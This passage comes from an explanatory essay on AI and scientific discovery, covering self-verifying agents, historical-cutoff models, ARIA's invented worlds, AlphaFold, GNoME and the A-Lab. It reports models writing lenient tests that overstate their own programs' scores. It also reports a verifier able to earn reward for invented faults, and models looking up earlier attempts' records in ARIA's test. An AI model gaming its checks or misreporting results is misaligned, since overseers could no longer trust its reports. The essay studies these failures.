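and it keeps shrinking towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original error remains forever. The share of outside data can therefore dwindle to almost nothing without doing harm, but only if it dwindles slowly enough. This is a very simple model of training, and the outside influence need not be data at all. Zenil and colleagues don't count Go programs or theorem provers as closed loops, since fixed rules decide what succeeds.

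### Agents that write their own tests

A model that writes software can also write the tests for it. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write programs that play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model revised its program and the tests it used to judge the program. The researchers measured how well the programs actually played but didn't tell the models the results.

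All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, yet 15 of them did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in every game, including Pong, which its program lost 21 to 0. Lenient tests may not fully explain the gap, because the hidden evaluation changed how the games responded to the controls, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous move, and the models could not observe this.

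Guo and colleagues then added a hidden trial that compared each new program with the previous one. The model learned only whether the new program had been accepted or rejected. Gemini-3-Flash's final score at Breakout rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5. Five of six models did worse when they were also shown the trial's scores. The trial could stop a model from replacing a good program with a bad one, but the model still had to write a good program first, and two of the four models tested at Pong lost every point even with the trial.

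The models' own tests helped in a smaller comparison on Breakout, where every method had the same number of revisions. The average score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the model's own tests decided whether to keep the previous program, and 15.4 with the hidden trial. In the main experiment, however, GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 under its own tests, compared with 15.2 with the hidden trial.

### Faster search and wider reach

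In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) points out that a system can get better at finding answers its verifier accepts without changing which answers the verifier could accept. Lu demonstrates this with tiny programs made of seven logic gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs. The task is to find the one that behaves as required, and a checker tests each candidate.

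Trying the programs blindly took an average of 1,094 checks. When the checker also supplied an input on which the rejected program had failed, the search could skip every other program that would fail on that input, which cut the average to 10.42 checks. Both methods always found the answer, so the second needed about a hundredth as many checks but could solve no additional problems. If the rules allowed changes to only four of the gates, only 81 programs were possible, and no search method could reach any others.

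Lu's experiments used no neural network, and real scientific problems don't come with a complete list of candidate theories. But Lu's results illustrate how a better reasoner might need far fewer experiments, though it would still need some. An experiment that shows how a theory fails, not just that it fails, can also rule out many other theories.

Lu also proves that a majority vote over independent runs of the same checker makes the checker more reliable but doesn't change which answers it accepts. So if a model grades its own theories and consistently judges a correct one to be wrong, it will never keep that theory, however many times it generates it.

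### Self-verification in mathematics

The best evidence for self-grading comes from mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to find faults in its own proofs.

The researchers first asked mathematicians to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier to criticise each proof and predict its score. But the verifier could earn full marks for giving a bad proof a low score, even if the faults it described did not exist. So the mathematicians also scored the criticisms, and the researchers trained a second verifier to check whether the faults were real.

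Next, they trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes. The new reward weighted proof quality at 0.76 and self-assessment accuracy at 0.24. A model that wrote a worthless proof could still earn up to 0.24 by rating it as worthless, but earned nothing if it rated the proof as perfect.

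The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, criticised each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to write better proofs over as many as 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs.

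These gains trace back to an external signal, since the verifiers learned from human scores. But in the last two rounds of training, the verifiers labelled all the new proofs automatically, and in spot checks their labels agreed well with expert opinion. The verifiers could extend a limited amount of human judgement to new proofs because the mistakes in a proof are on the page, where more careful reading can find them. A physical question, such as whether lead falls faster than wood, can't be settled by rereading and needs an experiment.

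Other methods differ in how much outside help they use. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a verifier to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution, so despite its name, the method needs someone to supply that solution. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) is stronger evidence for internal verification. According to Chen and colleagues, it starts with only a list of questions and trains the model on the answers that the model itself accepts. It improved results in mathematics, science and coding without correct answers, tools or an outside teacher.

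Self-Verified Distillation used Qwen3 models, which He and colleagues list among those that owe their performance to training on problems with known answers. The method may therefore be drawing out abilities, including the ability to judge answers, that this earlier external signal helped to create. That would still be useful, just as it was useful for Einstein to work out more from measurements that others had already made.

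Some of the disagreement about self-improvement is over what counts as "self". In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) hope that models will eventually improve beyond human-level intelligence without continuous human supervision. But their definition allows outside verifiers and interaction with an environment, as long as the process runs automatically. A robot laboratory that ran experiments without human help would qualify, even though experiments would be checking the model's ideas, not the model itself.

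### Larger models

Many of these experiments used small models, and larger ones are probably better at checking their own reasoning. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that the smallest models it tested were generally no better at judging answers than at producing them, so they could not improve by grading themselves. With some verification methods, the advantage of judging over producing grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. Failures in small models may therefore be weak evidence of what a frontier model can do with a long argument.

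Making a model larger helps less with facts that have left few records. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both give and recognise the right answer for well-recorded events, only recognise it for less well-recorded ones, and do neither for the most obscure. They were not fully reliable on lottery numbers for any year.

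Shared mistakes could become a bigger problem as models improve. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including judges from different companies, than in their main group of ten. This is possibly because better models make fewer random mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes comes from shared beliefs. If so, counting how many of them agree would overstate the evidence more than it does with weaker models.

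## Language models asked to discover physical laws

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

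The best current models can't be used for this test because their training text already covers relativity. They answer questions about established physics very well. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers from Yale and elsewhere examined 250 model answers marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real errors in physics. After the researchers fixed the flawed questions, scores that had been as low as 30 per cent rose to as much as 94 per cent. But a model that can answer questions about relativity might not have been able to discover it, and testing that requires training a new model on text written before relativity.

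### The rules of the test

*The Einstein Test* (2025) had already proposed a more detailed version. A committee chooses a historical breakthrough, collects what people knew before it, and asks the system to solve the open problems of the time. The system passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one or better. Experts act as the system's research assistants and supply the result of any experiment it asks for that was possible at the time.

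The research assistants make a big difference because they can supply new measurements. A system working on gravity could ask them how far starlight bends near the Sun, which astronomers could have measured at any suitable eclipse. The answer would rule out both Nordström's theory and Einstein's draft. A system without assistants would have to rely on Mercury's orbit, so if it passed the test, that would be stronger evidence of what can be discovered by reasoning from existing data.

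The cutoff date matters too. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and his first estimate of the bending of light by the Sun in 1911. A system trained on everything up to 1911 could read his central idea and would only have to find the geometry and the equations. Testing whether it could have come up with the idea itself would require a cutoff of 1906 or earlier.

A system could also reason well and still fail. Nordström's theory was sensible given the evidence available in 1913, and Einstein took it seriously, but the examiners would have to mark it wrong.

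### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose an earlier cutoff. His 3.3-billion-parameter model, Machina Mirabilis, learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. Hla gave it the key observations behind quantum mechanics and relativity, and the assumptions that later turned out to be faulty. He even gave it the thought experiment about the lift, according to Zhang Jiaxin's (2026) *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's summary of Philip Ball's article in *Nature*.

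The model usually failed, but some of its answers contained fragments of the right ideas. When Hla asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, it suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This resembles Einstein's proposal of 1905 that light comes in packets, now called photons. But Einstein's proposal included a formula:

energy of the fastest electrons = hf − W

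Here f is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant, and W is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts, so the fastest electrons leave with 0.8, however dim the light is. A packet of red light carries only about 1.8, so red light frees no electrons, however bright it is. Experimenters could test these predictions, but no specific prediction followed from the model's remark about pulses.

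Hla thinks the model was most likely imitating its sources. This is plausible because George Stokes explained X-rays in the late 1890s as a succession of irregular pulses in the ether, and the model might have picked up the phrase from a discussion of X-rays.

Still, Hla's model was tiny by current standards, so its failure says little about what a better one could do. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so talkie needed about

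(13 / 3.3) × (260 / 22) = 47

times as much as Hla's model. It can't take the 1911 test, because general relativity was well known by 1930. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, lists several other historical models, including one with 7 billion parameters labelled 1913.

The limited supply of old text restricts how large such models can be. Levine and colleagues hope to collect more than a trillion tokens, which they estimate would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Much of the text is also in poor condition. With the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. And talkie learned mainly from English text, whereas much of the physics and geometry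 that Einstein used was written in German, French or Italian.

### Leakage

Historical models can also learn facts from after the period they are meant to represent. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The current version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can enter the training data through books catalogued under the wrong date, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. The newest transcription programs make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used two of Anthropic's Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which may also have introduced modern habits.

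A very small leak of later text into the training data could ruin a test of whether a model can discover relativity. If one in a million of the 22 billion tokens in Hla's collection came from a later source, the collection would contain 22,000 such tokens, enough to explain general relativity several times over. Leakage can't explain why Hla's model failed, since it could only have helped. But if a historical model ever succeeds, researchers will have to search its training data for the answer before crediting it with a discovery.

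### Choosing the question

Hla's prompts also told the model what to think about. In 1911 few physicists thought gravity needed a new theory, so anyone told to consider gravity and accelerating lifts would have had a large head start on most of them.

Such hints are hard to avoid. The Einstein Test proposal warns examiners not to point out facts that seem important only in hindsight, but for special relativity it suggests asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation when Einstein published his theory in 1905. The theory predicted it, so the question gives away part of the answer.

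Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that choosing questions is the main skill AI systems lack. They see no fundamental limit on AI creativity, and point out that a system can easily come up with new ideas if it can search through enough of them. The hard part is judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Good physicists do this partly by instinct and rarely write down how, so models have little to learn it from.

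A simple calculation shows how much time such judgement can save. Suppose physics has 100 unexplained facts, one of which would lead to a new theory, and each takes a year to investigate. A physicist who studied them in random order would need about 50 years on average, while one who was told which fact to study would need one year. A company could avoid the wait by running 100 copies of a model, one for each fact. But the copies might produce 100 plausible new theories, and somebody would have to find out which were true, using old records to rule out some and new experiments to test the rest.

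Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into three groups:

- new solutions and predictions
- new laws
- new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity.

They find AI contributions in the first two groups but none in the third. They also worry about the trend. Early programs such as BACON looked for explicit formulas in data, whereas prominent recent systems such as the weather forecaster GraphCast predict very accurately without providing a theory that people can understand.

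They partly blame training that rewards models for giving answers most people would accept, since a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first. But this can't be the whole explanation, because AI systems have overturned accepted ideas in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit-distance conjecture by combining techniques from two fields. Zhang reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, though it built on ideas already in the literature. Mathematicians could check the disproof regardless of what they had expected, whereas a physicist with a strange new principle may have to wait years for an experiment. A model would need some reason to keep working on the idea in the meantime.

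### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy goes further and argues that language models can't make discoveries like Einstein's at all. The argument depends on a distinction between three kinds of reasoning, which Zahavy takes from the philosopher Charles Peirce. They can be illustrated with a closed lift in which someone drops two different balls:

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Applies a rule to a case to get a result | Balls dropped in an accelerating lift land together. This lift is accelerating, so the balls will land together. |
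| Induction | Finds a rule from many cases and results | The balls landed together in 100 accelerating lifts, so they always will. |
| Abduction | Proposes a cause or a new rule to explain a surprising result | The balls landed together. They would if the lift were accelerating, so perhaps it is. |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. In the last example, the balls would also land together if the lift were standing still on Earth. Einstein's equivalence principle was bolder than either explanation because it was a new rule covering both situations.

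Zahavy then argues that Einstein reached his axioms by abduction, because neither induction nor deduction can explain the discovery. Induction can't explain it because Newton's theory fitted almost all the data. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost nothing to correct, and might have accounted for Mercury's orbit by adding a planet. Deduction needs axioms to start from, so it can't explain where they came from. In Zahavy's view, Einstein made the abductive step by imagining what a person inside the lift would see and feel. Language models have only text, so Zahavy calls them "structurally incapable" of this step. Zahavy proposes giving models simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting the lift's cable to see what happens.

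### Whether the argument works

Zahavy's claim is too strong for abduction in general, though it is more plausible if limited to new principles like Einstein's. When a model uses an error message to work out which line of code caused the error, it is reasoning from a surprising result to a likely cause. Zahavy also describes the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require the solver to infer a hidden rule from a few examples, as a test of the logical part of abduction. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version of these puzzles in May 2025. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent.

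The elimination of induction also overlooks clues other than prediction errors. Zahavy accepts that a model could detect the conflict between the constant speed of light and Newton's idea of time, much as it might detect a bug in a program. That conflict gave Einstein something to correct even though Newton's predictions were good. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was another clue, because it was a coincidence in Newton's theory. A system that looked for contradictions and unexplained coincidences as well as prediction errors would have had good reason to study gravity.

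Einstein's idea also probably did not require a body. He imagined objects floating beside a falling person, but this follows from the fact that all objects fall at the same rate, which a model can read in a book. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and picturing the fall may well have helped him notice the idea. But this is evidence about how one man thought, and a different kind of reasoner might reach the same idea another way.

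Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. Since Einstein had published the most important of them by 1911, a model could in theory pass Hassabis's test without making the jump that Zahavy thinks is impossible.

No experiment supports the claim that language models are structurally incapable of the jump. Zahavy reconstructs one discovery and reasons about what models lack. To test the claim, researchers could take two otherwise similar models, let one practise in simulated worlds, and compare how often each found new principles.

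### What a simulated world can teach

For Einstein's problem, a simulator's laws and data could have been misleading. Suppose programmers in 1911 had built a simulated lift using Newton's law of gravity and Maxwell's equations for light. When a model cut the cable, everything in the lift would have floated, because the programmers had made gravitational mass equal to inertial mass. If they had made the gravitational mass of lead 0.1 per cent too large, a lead ball would have drifted about 5 millimetres relative to the other objects in the first second, and the model would have learned that lead falls faster.

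The model then shines a beam of light across the lift. When the lift is accelerating through empty space, the beam curves relative to the walls. When the lift is standing on Earth, the beam goes straight, because gravity in this simulator doesn't affect light. The model would conclude that a beam of light can distinguish gravity from acceleration, which Einstein denied. His principle was a guess that the accepted laws were incomplete, and a simulator built from those laws would have produced evidence against it.

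A simulator that learned from videos of real lifts wouldn't help either, because gravity bends light too little inside a lift for ordinary video to show it. Light crosses a lift two metres wide in about 7 billionths of a second, and in that time gravity bends the beam downwards by roughly an eighth of the width of a proton.

A model may not find the right law even when the data contain it. Zhang describes an experiment in which Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model came up with a different wrong law for each system. A stronger preference for laws that hold everywhere might have led it to Newton's law without more observations, since that one simple law already explained every system.

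### ARIA's invented worlds

Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, which would work for frontier models because the answers aren't in any book. In June 2026 the British research funding agency ARIA published the results of one such test in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, which describes five virtual worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules, which are nothing like those on Earth, and three to six instruments for making changes and measurements. ARIA has kept the rules secret to keep them out of training data.

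The model works through a program called Albert, which divides the research into steps:

1. An explorer uses the instruments to make some first observations.
2. A theorist proposes several hypotheses and an experiment to test each.
3. A director chooses which hypothesis to test next.
4. A technician runs the experiment, and the process returns to the theorist.

When the records get too long, another part of Albert condenses them into notes. Albert stops when the director judges that it has found all the rules, or after 24 hours.

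Each model made three attempts at each world, and only its best attempt counted. It got a point for each correct rule, nothing for a partly correct one, and no penalty for a wrong one. ARIA then added up the points for all five worlds and converted the total to a score between 0 and 1. Gemini and GPT models did the marking, and people checked many of their decisions. ARIA gives these results for two of the newest models:

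| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | all but one | all |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | no more than 3 of 5 | no more than 3 of 5 |
| Physics | no more than 3 of 5 | no more than 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | no more than 3 of 5 | no more than 3 of 5 |

If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25, for a score of 0.72, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found at most 16, for a score of 0.64. In ecology, physics and genetics, there were some rules that no model found.

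ARIA also plotted model scores by release date, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and saw a significant increase over the last six months. All of these models came out before GPT-6 Astra, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

The scoring is generous, though. A model with an even chance of finding each of five rules in any attempt will find 2.5 on average, but its best of three attempts will average 3.4. Wrong rules also carry no penalty, so a model could score well by submitting a long list of guesses. A scientist given that list would still have to find out which rules were right.

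ARIA also had a problem with leakage. In early runs, some models looked for records of previous attempts instead of redoing the experiments, so ARIA blocked access to those records. ARIA also warns that any worlds designed with help from AI models might suit those models unusually well.

In a separate test, models had to make the best material they could from 40 imaginary compounds, and each experiment reduced their score. Some versions of Albert could write programs or keep notes on which strategies had worked in previous runs. These abilities made surprisingly little difference, and writing programs sometimes led to long debugging.

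### Why thought alone can't find arbitrary laws

No amount of thought could have revealed the rules of ARIA's worlds, because people made them up and could just as easily have chosen others. Suppose each of a world's five rules says that some outcome depends on one of six quantities in one of four ways. There are then 6 × 4 = 24 possibilities for each rule, and

24⁵ = 7,962,624

possible worlds. All of them are free of contradictions, so a reasoner without instruments would have about a one in 8 million chance of guessing the right one.

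An experiment with two equally likely results rules out half the possibilities. Since 2²³ is slightly more than 8 million, 23 well-chosen experiments could be enough to identify the world. A less skilful experimenter who tested the possibilities for each rule one at a time might need 23 experiments per rule, or 115 in total. Better reasoning could therefore save four-fifths of the experiments. Instruments that gave more detailed readings could reduce the number further, but at least one experiment would still be needed.

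The real world is easier to reason about in one way, because its laws are related to each other. Einstein could use those relations to rule out most possible theories of gravity before he began. ARIA deliberately removed this help by choosing laws unlike those on Earth, so its results probably understate how far a model could get by thinking about real physics. But the models had an advantage over real scientists, because their instruments were programs that computed the results, while Einstein had to wait years for an eclipse.

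## Protein structures and new materials: predictions from recorded measurements

The models in ARIA's test had to learn everything about their worlds by themselves, but AI systems that predict protein shapes could learn from measurements biologists had recorded over half a century. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins it was tested on about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, without a new experiment on each one. DeepMind's predictions of new materials, announced in 2023, have been much harder to trust.

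### The two records behind AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is easy to read from DNA. In principle the shape follows from that order and the laws of physics, but the calculation is far too large. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) cites the biologist Cyrus Levinthal's estimate that a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ different shapes. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers were turning from pure physics to statistics by about 2010.

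AlphaFold learned partly from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, many by passing X-rays through crystals. Kohli (2026) says in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that a single structure can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $100,000 each, the structures in the collection would have cost about $17 billion.

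The other was a set of databases holding billions of protein sequences, most of them from proteins whose shapes nobody had measured. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes, so comparing their sequences gives clues to which parts of the protein touch. Suppose a large amino acid at position 20 fits against a small one at position 85. If a mutation replaces the large one with a smaller one, it leaves a gap, which a second mutation can fill by putting a larger amino acid at position 85. Across many species, the two positions then tend to change together.

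Positions that change together do not always touch. If position 20 touches 85, and 85 touches 140, then 20 and 140 will also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that methods developed from around 2010 dealt with this by analysing all the pairs at once. AlphaFold went further by learning directly from measured structures how to turn a set of related sequences into a shape.

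The sequences are also, loosely, a record of experiments. Organisms whose proteins don't work tend to die out, so each surviving sequence is evidence of what works. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Removing two large sequence databases lowered the average score by only 6.1 points out of 100, but a few proteins lost more than 20 points.

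AlphaFold was also trained on its own output. The researchers used an early version to predict about 350,000 structures, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new version on a mixture of 75 per cent predictions and 25 per cent measured structures. This self-grading improved accuracy considerably, but the early version had learned to produce its confidence scores from measured structures, which also stayed in the training mixture throughout.

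### A blind contest

Lupas and colleagues recount that some of the successes reported in predicting protein shapes in the early 1990s may have come from people who already knew the answers. In 1994 a group led by John Moult therefore started CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, competitors submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the laboratory results without knowing which team made which prediction.

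The main score, called GDT, is the average of four percentages, which are the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If the shares are 80, 92, 98 and 100 per cent, the score is

(80 + 92 + 98 + 100) / 4 = 92.5

A score of about 20 is close to random, and one of about 50 means the overall layout is right. At the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. Its median error along the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 per cent, was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best system had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

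The results were so good that one assessor wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas's laboratory had failed for almost a decade to interpret its X-ray data for a microbial protein. X-ray detectors record how bright the scattered rays are but not how their waves line up, and researchers often need a nearly correct model of the protein to fill in the missing information. AlphaFold's model was good enough to solve the structure quickly using the old data, which already contained most of the information needed.

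CASP tests a method on a sample of proteins. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and nobody will measure most of them, so users have to rely on AlphaFold's confidence scores. Researchers can check these scores against structures that laboratories measure later. Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and accuracy on 10,795 structures newer than the training data.

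In some cases, predictions now help correct measured structures. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that computed models helped an assessor suggest improvements to three of the measured structures at CASP16, the 2024 contest. They think predictions for most single proteins already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows.

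### Where the records run out

CASP16 also tested harder problems, with much worse results:

| Task | What was on record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of single proteins | Very many structures and related sequences | Near the limit of experimental accuracy |
| An antibody attached to its target | No history of paired changes between the two | Even the strongest group did poorly on 3 of 8 |
| Shapes of RNA, a relative of DNA | Few structures | Almost all poor without a similar known structure |
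| Proteins with several distinct shapes | Often only some of the shapes | High accuracy for a previously unknown shape in 1 of 10 cases |
| How strongly small molecules bind to proteins | Limited measurements | Rank correlation of 0.42 |

Antibody binding is hard to predict because an animal can develop a new antibody within weeks. The antibody and its target haven't evolved together for millions of years, so there are no paired changes to show where they touch. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30 per cent of its prediction targets were highly challenging, especially those with antibodies, and that each group got only about a quarter of the highly challenging ones right.

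Many proteins change shape as they work, but a crystal usually captures only one shape. AlphaFold learned to predict the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which may not be the one a biologist needs. In another CASP16 test, competitors had to describe the range of positions taken by a flexible link between two parts of a protein. None of the 35 entries came close to matching both laboratory measurements.

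Single mutations cause a different problem. A protein with one changed amino acid has almost the same relatives as the original, so AlphaFold often predicts nearly the same shape for both, even if the change would stop the protein from folding. Even a correct shape may not reveal the harm. In sickle-cell disease, one change barely alters the shape of each haemoglobin molecule but makes the molecules stick together in long fibres. However, Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention that several groups in 2022 correctly predicted an unfamiliar rearrangement caused by a single mutation.

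The result on binding strength is the most surprising. A rank correlation of 0.42, on the measure CASP used, means that a method comparing two molecules picked the stronger binder about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the organisers then gave competitors the measured structures, the competitors' predictions did not improve. So a perfect predictor of shape would still leave the problem of predicting binding strength unsolved.

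CASP (2026) chose the categories for this year's contest, CASP17, mainly from areas where current methods fail, including proteins with few known relatives. For small molecules, one response is to collect more data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe OpenBind, a British project that aims to measure 500,000 structures of molecules attached to proteins within five years. That is about three times as many structures as AlphaFold 2 had available for training.

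### Folding with and without the databases

General-purpose AI agents can now predict protein shapes too, but in a recent test they depended heavily on records. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) gave 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the proteins from CASP16 and let the agents write programs, but not use other neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, had an average GDT score of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures. Without those databases it scored 24.1, not far above random.

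Even 24.1 may depend partly on recorded data. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, showed models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. The latest Claude models could predict it, but not after Tu shuffled the sequence. No other models tested could predict it. Tu concludes that these Claude models had trained on large numbers of protein sequences.

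The agents were also bad at telling which of their attempts was better. Zheng found that physics-based scoring programs hardly beat guessing when choosing between two attempts by the same agent. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores do far better. In CASP16, when they were used to pick the best of about 8,000 models of a protein, the choice was typically only 0.02 worse than the true best on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are internal checks, but AlphaFold's probably works better because AlphaFold learned its scores from measured structures, while the physics programs use simplified laws that are too rough to separate two similar shapes.

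### GNoME's approximate judge

GNoME, DeepMind's system for finding new crystals (solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern), had to rely on another kind of approximate physics. It started from about 20,000 stable materials known from experiments and another 28,000 known from calculation. In 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures and picked out about 380,000 as the most stable. Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, estimates that this equals 800 years of progress.

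A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same ingredients has lower energy. GNoME's neural network estimated each candidate's energy, and a slower calculation called density functional theory then checked the promising ones. The results were used to train the network further. In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Du calls the slower calculation the system's "ground-truth oracle" but notes that it is an approximation. Computers can solve the exact quantum equations only for tens of atoms.

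The approximation can be badly wrong. Its standard versions predict that the parent compound of the copper-oxide superconductors conducts electricity like a metal, when it is actually an insulator. Even small errors matter when judging stability, because competing structures are often close in energy. Suppose the calculation puts a crystal 0.01 electronvolts per atom below its best competitor, and its typical error is 0.03. With no other evidence, the chance that the crystal is more stable than its competitor is only about 63 per cent. Searching through millions of candidates makes this worse, because the search favours those that look stable only because of errors in the calculation.

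A network trained and tested against the same calculation will learn the calculation's errors too. GNoME's accuracy figures therefore measure how well it predicts the calculation's results, and they could reach 100 per cent even if many of its crystals were impossible to make.

DeepMind reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This outside evidence is encouraging, but it covers only about 0.2 per cent of the 380,000, and chemists don't choose what to make at random. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through the list and found little sign of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. The list may still be a useful source of candidates, and Kohli agrees that laboratories must make and test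 the promising ones.

### The A-Lab's X-ray patterns

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, seemed to provide such a test. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and took X-ray patterns of the products. Software chose the recipes, interpreted the patterns and decided what to try next. The team targeted 58 predicted materials that it believed nobody had made before, and in 2023 it reported making 41 of them in 17 days.

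In 2024 a group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reviewed the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms were disordered. In other cases the predicted structure fitted the X-ray pattern poorly, or chemists had already reported the compound.

An oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom shows how disorder can cause this mistake. Each nickel atom has a fixed place in the repeating pattern if the oxide is ordered, whereas nickel and magnesium share places at random if it is disordered. Chemists have long known that the two metals mix this way, so only the ordered version would be a new material.

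Both versions produce nearly the same strong X-ray peaks, because both have layers of atoms about 2.1 ångströms apart. X-rays of wavelength λ produce a peak at an angle 2θ that depends on the spacing d:

sin θ = λ / 2d

With a common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, a spacing of 2.1 ångströms gives a peak at 43 degrees. In the ordered version, alternate layers contain different amounts of nickel, so the pattern repeats only every 4.2 ångströms. This adds a weaker peak at about 21 degrees, which the disordered version lacks.

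Only the weak peak distinguishes the ordered version from the disordered one. The A-Lab's software searched for a match to the ordered target, and it accepted matches that could equally well have come from a known disordered compound.

The stability calculations had encouraged the mistake. They usually treat crystals as ordered and at absolute zero, but furnaces are hot, and heat favours disorder. For a random mixture of one part nickel to three parts magnesium at 1,200 kelvin (about 930°C), the advantage is

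−kT × (0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75) = 0.058 electronvolts per metal atom

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. An ordered crystal that wins by less than this at absolute zero would lose to the disordered version in the furnace.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, acknowledged that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The robots made and measured real samples, so a lack of experiments was not the problem. Palgrave and Schoop's group found the errors by reasoning more carefully about the recorded patterns, without remaking any of the compounds.

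The same mistake occurred in 2025. Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI system that designs crystals with requested properties, proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and a laboratory made it. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the compound was the disordered form of a material known since 1972 and was already in MatterGen's training data.

### Autonomous laboratories since

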